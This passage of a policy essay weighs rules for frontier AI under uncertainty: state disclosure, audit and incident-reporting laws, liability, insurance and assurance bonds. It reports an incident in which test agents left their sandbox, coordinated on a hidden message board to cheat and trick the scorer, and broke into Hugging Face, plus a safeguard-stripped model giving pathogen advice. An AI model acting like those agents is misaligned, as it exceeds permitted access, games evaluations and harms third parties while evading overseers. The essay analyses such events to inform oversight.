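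Howell's argument is mainly about ignorance. Much of the debate over AI is instead about deep uncertainty, because people have already named the dangers, such as losing control of a model. The argument doesn't show that rules are useless against those dangers. General precautions can also help against unforeseen ones, just as a fire exit helps people escape no matter how the fire started.

Compensation works only if the company can pay and the victims survive to claim. Insurance might make careless developers pay more in advance, but insurers have been pulling back. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate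 how often losses will occur and how large they will be, so it probably faces much the same problem as a regulator. CSIS warns that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. Howell's alternative could therefore restrict the use of AI quite severely without any legislature choosing to do so.

### The case for acting now

Tokson argues that uncertainty alone should not rule out regulation, and the decisions on lead and on the fibres in Lake Superior support this claim. His further claim, that meaningful regulation is now the best choice, better even than a flexible wait-and-see policy, is much harder to defend. To establish it, he would have to compare particular rules with the alternatives.

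He had begun that work with two other law professors. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the government should oversee how AI is designed, trained, tested and released, as well as how it is used. They open with an experiment in which MIT researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but the experiment shows how little control a developer keeps over a model once other people can modify it.

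They suggest that developers might need a licence before building a new system or using one in a new setting. To get it, a developer might have to show that the system is safe and accurate, or show a plan for disasters. Like Howell, they accept that nobody can foresee every harm, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think rules for particular uses will leave gaps wherever a harm is new, while oversight of the technology itself can catch harms that nobody predicted. Which conclusion is right depends on whether inspectors can find harms without knowing what to look for. They might well notice a model that evades its controls, but they would have more trouble noticing a gradual effect on politics or employment.

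Arbel and colleagues don't want a ban. They give four replies to people who fear that regulation would deprive society of AI's benefits. First, many of the benefits also bring harms, such as economic growth that puts people out of work. Second, avoiding extinction may be worth the loss of enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing things without advanced AI. Third, the government could relax the rules in an emergency, such as an asteroid or pandemic that AI might help to stop. Fourth, caution is the more ethical choice, especially since later generations can still choose to speed up.

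The reply about emergencies is the weakest, because a country can't suddenly use an AI system it has put off developing. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this in a footnote, where they answer that being slightly better prepared for uncertain dangers can't justify leaving AI unregulated. That rebuts an objection to all regulation, but not an objection to rules that would greatly slow development.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that the evidence about AI's dangers is limited, but they think whether this justifies delay depends on the kind of rule. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede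 that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules can produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 goals for such rules. For example, the rules could require developers to register frontier models, even those they don't plan to release. Developers could also be required to let outsiders assess the risks, and to report serious incidents promptly. The law could protect employees who report violations.

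Under the old chemicals law, which had no such rules, the EPA needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order the tests that would provide that evidence. AI developers also have reasons not to collect or publish bad news, so a government that waits for evidence may be waiting for companies to volunteer it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may help someone sue them. They also recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

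The paper is less convincing when it compares calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. One prominent article making such a call had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it didn't disclose. They should have disclosed those ties, but a demand for evidence can be right even when it suits the person making it. Process rules also have drawbacks. Registration is cheap, as Casper and colleagues say, but an independent assessment of every frontier model would cost more, and its findings could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, which is what their opponents ask for.

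### When is it worth waiting?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends that the government apply existing laws to AI and gather evidence before it writes new mandates. ICLE says this would preserve the "option value" of waiting before the government imposes irreversible costs. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has made "radical optionality" a theme of its work in 2026. The term refers to research and policy that preserve flexibility while AI's path is uncertain. People who want to keep options open can still disagree about which options may soon be lost.

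In 2006 Sunstein used the same idea to argue for precaution. If a harm is irreversible and knowledge is likely to improve, a society may reasonably give something up now to keep its choice open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. He recognized that precautions can also cause irreversible losses.

A simple calculation shows when delaying a model's release is worthwhile. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 billion, and that holding it back for a year would cost $50 billion in lost benefits. Let r be the chance that a year of research would reveal the danger, if there is one. Let w be the chance that people would notice the danger after release, early enough to withdraw the model.

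If the developer releases the model now, the expected loss in billions of dollars is 100 × (1 − w). If the developer waits a year, society pays $50 billion and still faces an expected loss of 100 × (1 − r) × (1 − w). Waiting is therefore better when

100 × r × (1 − w) > 50.

Waiting a year helps only if someone uses the time to do research that could reveal the danger. If people would never notice the danger in time once the model was in use, the wait is worth its $50 billion cost only if the research has a better than even chance of revealing it. If they would notice in time in 60% of cases, the wait is not worth that cost even if the research is certain to succeed.

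People who want development to continue often assume that w is high, because engineers usually find and fix faults in software as people use it. They may also think r is low, since researchers learn a lot about new models by building and testing them. People who want to slow down fear that the first clear sign of danger will come too late. Under deep uncertainty, an agency can look for evidence about r and w even though it can't calculate the $100 billion.

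ICLE, however, recommends that the government wait while developers carry on. Waiting keeps the government's choice open only if rules adopted later would still work. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Arbel and colleagues note that people downloaded one popular language model 38 million times in February 2024. Withdrawing a model might also be impossible if it escaped human control.

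Delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies before AI helps to find a treatment gains nothing if later generations speed up, as Arbel and colleagues say they may be able to. Still, the losses from delay mostly stop growing when the delay ends, while extinction is permanent. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a short or easily reversed precaution than for a long one. In the example, a ten-year hold would cost $500 billion, five times the expected loss from the disaster.

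### What the Hugging Face intrusion changes

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human directing the attack. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but those that got stuck found ways onto it, exchanged messages without permission and looked for answers in other companies' systems.

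OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, because they thought it would reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't check for that, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

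This is much better evidence of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes than Tokson had in 2024, but nobody can derive a probability of extinction from it. Even the share of agents that joined the attack (700 of 1,200, or 58%) doesn't give the chance that an agent will misbehave, because these agents faced unusually hard tasks under reduced safeguards. Most of the activity also came from a single model, and the agents influenced each other. Like experts who all rely on the same study, they count as far fewer than 1,200 independent cases.

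The incident is more informative about whether people notice danger in time. An agent left the first message on May 12, and in late May a team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On July 5, after the agents caused an outage, security staff opened an investigation. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or how significant it was. The agents had a new message board by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

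OpenAI therefore had a warning about six weeks before the intrusion and didn't act on it effectively. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. An early warning helps only if the people who see it understand it and tell someone who can stop the work. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt that developers will reliably catch problems without outside pressure.

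People who favour restraint can reply that the damage was limited and that OpenAI responded without a new law. It disclosed its role within two days of the alert, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, had failed as much as security had. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour. If so, similar misconduct by a released model would have been easier to stop.

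METR and Redwood did not test that claim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report, says that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' work and took no payment. This was far more access than Microsoft offered after the Bing episode, but OpenAI decided what the outsiders could investigate.

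The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. It would probably have fallen outside both Howell's rules for particular uses and a law that required approval only before release. The oversight of training and testing that Arbel and colleagues propose would have covered it, although government inspectors might also have missed signs that OpenAI's own staff didn't understand. ICLE prefers to rely on existing law, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to apply to an attack that no human directed. Hugging Face might have a better claim for negligence.

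METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. To calculate how common incidents are, an agency would need companies to report both the number of incidents and how much they use their agents. It could then see whether a safeguard lowers the rate.

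### What each conclusion requires

Anyone defending a policy of no new rules has to believe that developers will usually notice serious problems in time, or that existing law gives them enough reason to. The events of July are evidence against both beliefs but don't disprove either.

A law that requires developers to report serious incidents can be justified with weaker assumptions. Its supporters must show that such incidents happen, that companies won't always disclose them voluntarily, and that reporting is worth the modest burden. They don't have to estimate the chance of extinction. The law would be useful even if that chance were zero, because an intrusion into another company's systems is a harm in itself. It therefore passes Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, and after OpenAI's admission, reasonable people can hardly deny that the problem exists.

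Licensing requires much more, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones well enough to justify the delay, and the agency would need a sensible way to handle a developer that can't prove whether its model is safe. The Hugging Face incident makes early oversight look more valuable, but it doesn't show that a government agency could do it well. Tokson's ambitious claim is therefore plausible for some rules but unproven for others.

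A long halt to frontier development would be harder still to justify. Its supporters would need to show that the danger is large, that a halt would reduce it rather than just move the work to another country, and that researchers would learn enough in the meantime. The legitimacy argument is most persuasive here, because a halt would require enormous sacrifices and reasonable people could reject every one of these premises.

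But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction also depends on a causal assumption. Another reader of their essay pointed out that AI has no clear baseline for measuring how much a policy changes the risk. Companies already try to make their models controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. Anyone comparing a restriction with the default must therefore estimate how safe developers would make their models without it. OpenAI misjudged how well it could contain its own models.

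## Which rules can be written while the risk is still unknown?

A reporting law needs less evidence of danger than a licence or a ban. Rules also differ in who pays if a product turns out to be more dangerous than people thought.

American states have started with rules that require little proof of risk. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that mainly makes developers disclose what they know.

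### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, the first law of this kind in the country, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, reprinted in a database of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous before these duties apply.

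A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
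- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

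A developer may release a model even if nobody knows whether it is dangerous, so the public bears most of the risk. The developer pays for the paperwork and for whatever tests it decides to run. Under the law, it discloses information it already has or chooses to look for, and much of that stays within the government. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

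The framework is the weakest part of the law. It must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and how the developer decides that a model is too capable to release without safeguards, but the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" is much less likely to be penalized for breaking its promise than one that commits to something precise. Developers must explain any material change within 30 days, so they can't quietly weaken a promise.

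Because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the most informative AI accident so far. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but this one caused neither. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also count, but OpenAI's agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The remaining possibility is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A lawyer could argue that an unsupervised cyberattack qualifies even if it does far less than $1 billion in damage, but the text is unclear on this. A better law would also require reports of serious near misses.

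Employees may reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. This is a much heavier burden than the law imposes on any developer's claim that its model is safe.

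New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, uses the same approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers.

### Outside audits

A law can also require an outside party to check the developer's account. Illinois did this in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state AI safety law of its kind, after California's and New York's. Unlike those laws, it requires a yearly independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

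The rest of SB 315 is close to the California law. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists a published framework, reports before release, and rules on what auditors may see and which of the auditors' findings developers must publish. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not have to adopt a framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

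Audits make the developer pay for some of the missing knowledge, and they produce information that the developer can't shape as easily. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied, not whether the model is safe. If a framework never mentions agents that break into other companies' systems, a developer could pass its audit while its agents do that. The developer also hires the auditor. Even METR and Redwood Research, which took no payment from OpenAI, agreed to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of their investigation. An auditor that hopes to be hired again may be less willing to object to such limits.

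California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is meant to make auditors more trustworthy. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an organization has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the company it assesses. The organization may charge that company market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

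The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law expressly makes it voluntary for developers to hire one of these organizations. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit under the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. That gives developers some reason to volunteer, though probably not those with the most to hide. The law may matter more in Illinois, where large developers will need auditors from 2028, just as California's criteria are due.

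### Approval before release

Under an approval system like the one for new drugs, a developer would have to persuade an agency that its model is safe before releasing it. Uncertainty about the risk would delay the release, which would hurt the developer and its customers and give the developer a strong reason to collect evidence. But if nobody could produce convincing evidence either way, the agency would have to block every model or approve some on weak grounds.

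California came closer to this in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

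Even so, SB 1047 would have let developers judge for themselves whether a risk was reasonable, with no official reviewing their tests or issuing a licence. The attorney general would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, which could be very difficult before an accident if the risk was deeply uncertain. The heaviest fines, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training and 30% for repeat violations, were for violations that had already caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

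Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues quote this phrase as an example of asking for too much evidence too soon.

His first objection has some force, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. Casper and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two decisions. If a rule restricts what developers may release, a poor threshold can block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. If the rule only requires documents, including a harmless model usually just creates some unnecessary paperwork. This defence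 does not apply to dangerous small models that the threshold leaves out.

New York's legislature made a similar retreat. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops this ban and follows California's law much more closely.

### Liability and insurance

A government could instead let developers release what they like and hold them strictly liable, which means they pay for any harm their products cause even if they were careful. This suits a new technology fairly well, because a victim who had to prove carelessness would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and there may be no established practice to point to. Even under strict liability, she would have to prove that the model caused her loss.

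In principle, this rule makes the developer pay for harm from unknown risks, but a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $5 billion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million but the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

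Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion, and agreed that the probability of the loss was 1%, would charge a premium of at least $1 billion and reduce it by about $500 million if the safeguard were used. But the insurer would need to know the probability to set the premium, and nobody knows it.

Congress dealt with the unknown risk of nuclear power by capping what the industry must pay after an accident. In 2007 the law professor Albert Lin, who later wrote with Tokson about AI, rejected a nanotechnology fund with a similar cap. According to a law firm's summary, Technology Law Source's *Size Matters* (2007), he argued that a cap moves costs from the industry to the government and potential victims. He is right about who pays, but supporters of nuclear power could reply that nobody would have built the plants without the cap.

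Lawsuits also produce information, because a company may have to hand over internal documents, but a company can avoid this by not writing the dangers down. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a jury punished Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, as a precedent for companies losing cases because of what their staff had written. They propose requiring developers to record risks and letting courts compare those records with competitors' records. A company with suspiciously thin records would then find it harder to defend itself.

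### Posting a bond

Liability comes too late if a company is bankrupt by the time its victims sue. An assurance bond avoids this by making the company set aside money for damages beforehand. In *Ecologic* (2010), the law professor Douglas Kysar proposes such bonds as a compromise between cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle. He thinks supporters of cost-benefit analysis appreciate how unpredictable markets are but treat nature as if regulators could model it, while supporters of precaution make the opposite mistake. A bond lets the company go ahead, so the market may still make discoveries, but holds the company financially responsible for the worst plausible harm.

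Suppose an agency decides that the worst credible accident from a new AI model is a cyberattack costing $4 billion, and requires the developer to post a bond for that amount. The developer could deposit the money itself, but it would probably pay a surety, a financial company that guarantees the sum for a fee. At a rate of 2%, the fee would be $80 million a year.

During the first year, the developer uses tests to convince the agency that the model can't carry out the most damaging attacks, and that the worst credible loss is now $1 billion. The bond shrinks to that amount, and the annual fee falls by $60 million to $20 million. The developer therefore had good reason to spend up to $60 million on tests for each year it expected the saving to last. If the model then causes $600 million in damage, the victims collect that amount from the bond. If it causes none and the developer eventually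 shows that no serious danger remains, the bond ends.

Under a bond, the developer pays more when the risk is poorly understood, so it can reduce the payment by learning more. This is the main advantage over a tax on risky models. Setting the right tax rate requires a good estimate of the long-run harm, and the government keeps the money even if the estimate was far too high. The surety also has a reason to investigate, because it loses money if the developer is careless.

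Bonds have a poor record in mining, where American law has used them since the 1970s. Kysar blames regulators who were unwilling to demand enough. The Summitville gold mine in Colorado had posted about $5 million when its owners went bankrupt, leaving a clean-up that cost more than $150 million. A 1986 federal study of 556 mines for metals and other hard minerals on public land in ten states found that only one operator had been required to post a bond. Indonesia's government set bonds for logging companies so far below the cost of replanting that many companies gave up the money. A state competing for AI companies might also be tempted to set bonds too low.

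Regulators would also have to decide how plausible a worst case must be before it counts, and how much evidence entitles the developer to its money back. Kysar leaves both questions open, and the answers determine how far a bond shifts the burden of proof. The bond would become unaffordable if the agency accepted every imaginable scenario, but would miss the dangers it was meant for if the agency accepted only scenarios with a known probability.

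A surety may refuse to guarantee a technology it doesn't understand. Kysar suggests that this would be powerful evidence that the potential harm is large compared with the benefits. That seems too strong, because a surety, like an insurer, might refuse even a harmless new technology if it has no record of past losses from which to set a fee. The bond requirement would then amount to a ban. Kysar also mentions a gentler version of the requirement, in which an industry-financed fund later replaces individual bonds and the public eventually takes over the liability.

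No bond could cover extinction. At Posner's minimum figure of $600 trillion, the bond would be about five times the world's annual output, and no company or surety could guarantee it. Even if one could, nobody would be left to collect, so a surety would have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction. The same is true of liability insurance.

A bond could still help indirectly. Kysar notes that a bond can guarantee that a company meets a standard, rather than compensate victims. An agency could make a developer forfeit part of its bond whenever a model escaped its test environment or the developer failed to report a serious incident. People would still be alive to collect those payments, and preventing small failures of control might make a large one less likely. But the size of the payment would be a policy choice, because nobody could calculate how much each escape adds to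 the risk of extinction.

### Several rules at once

Since each of these rules can fail, a government might do better with a mixture. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law review article, draws on public health, financial regulation and climate policy to suggest how to prepare for rare, very large harms from AI. The term "black swan" comes from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for events with extreme effects that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt doubts that AI developers will prevent such harms unprompted, because they are competing with one another and wouldn't suffer most of the damage.

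Kolt recommends that regulators try to anticipate large harms as well as immediate ones. Under Kolt's proposal, they would use a varied set of rules that can be scaled up quickly, keep testing new rules, and give more weight to worst cases in cost-benefit analysis. The last suggestion is similar to Farber's and also leaves open how much weight worst cases should get.

His more original advice is to vary the rules so that they don't all fail for the same reasons. If incident reporting and audits each miss 20% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons, only 4% will escape both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the auditors rely on the same company records as the incident reports, nearly 20% may escape both. The current state laws are vulnerable to this because frameworks, risk summaries and compliance audits all start from what the developer has chosen to examine. Whistleblower protection helps because it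 doesn't depend on the company's own account, and government testing would help for the same reason.

Kolt also worries about gradual damage, such as AI-generated text that makes politics more polarized. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes this because it requires a single incident and one of three listed kinds of behaviour. These requirements make the law easier to apply, but a state that relied on it alone would be unprepared for gradual harm.

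### Rules that expire or change

Regulators can also treat a rule as an experiment. Kysar recommends what the political scientist Charles Lindblom called "muddling through", in which officials take small steps, watch the results and adjust. This is sensible when they know too little to design the best rule, as long as mistakes show up early and do limited damage, but a small step towards an irreversible disaster may give no warning.

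The Securities and Exchange Commission ran an experiment of this kind. In 2005 it suspended a limit on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, for about 1,000 stocks and kept it for others. It found little harm and abolished the limit in 2007. The financial crisis followed, and in 2010 the commission brought back a milder limit. The trial had given good evidence about ordinary markets but very little about a crash. A year-long trial of an AI rule would have the same weakness if no serious danger arose during that year.

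An experiment could still measure the more common AI failures. For example, a developer could apply a new safeguard to a random half of 10,000 agent tasks. If agents broke out of their test environment 40 times without the safeguard and 20 times with it, the safeguard would probably be worth keeping. Comparing whole companies would be much less informative, because only a handful train frontier models.

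A federal agency would need clear authority from Congress to run such trials. In *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC* (2020), the D.C. Circuit threw out the SEC's planned trial of new limits on stock exchange fees. The judges held that Congress had not authorized the commission to impose a costly rule on the exchanges merely to learn whether there was a problem worth regulating. Under deep uncertainty, however, learning whether there is a problem may be the best reason to act. Congress could address this by saying in the statute that the agency may require trials for this purpose.

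Lawmakers writing a temporary rule must also decide whether it expires automatically or stays until someone repeals it. If it expires automatically, its supporters must prove that it is still needed, and they lose if the evidence is unclear. Otherwise, its opponents must prove that it is no longer needed. SB 53 has no expiry date, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and companies covered. The Governor of California (2025) presented this as a way to keep the law responsive. Only the legislature can adopt the updates, so an outdated threshold remains in force if legislators do nothing.

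### What developers and the states must prove

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, 30% if repeated | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 1, 2026 |
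| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as SB 53 | Framework, incident reports | $1 million, $3 million if repeated | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Mainly large frontier developers, as in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus yearly audits | Civil fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| SB 813, California | Auditors that seek state designation | Yearly reports on methods and independence | None for developers | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |

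No American law requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Laws on particular uses may still apply. For example, a company that sold a model as a medical device could need the FDA's permission for that product, but not to release the general-purpose model.

Under SB 53, a large developer must show that it has published the required documents and made the required reports. To collect a penalty, the attorney general must prove that the developer failed to publish or report, made a false or misleading statement, or broke its own framework. She can enforce the law while the risk is unknown because she doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. For the same reason, she can't use the law to stop a developer that openly describes a serious danger, follows its framework and releases the model anyway.

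The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of its yearly revenue. A developer that would lose more than that by delaying a release might pay the penalty instead, although the bad publicity could cost it more. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as borrowing many of its core duties from the other two, so most of these limits apply there as well.

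The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will want to operate in all three states. Congress has passed no comparable statute. When SB 813 became law, McNerney said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself.

The federal government has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In California, however, a large developer that falsely claimed to have the promised controls might have to pay a penalty, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers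 to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

State laws could also lose their force. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. Congress could override the state laws directly, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own. If Congress removed the state duties without adding federal ones, developers would no longer have to report even the incidents that these laws now cover.
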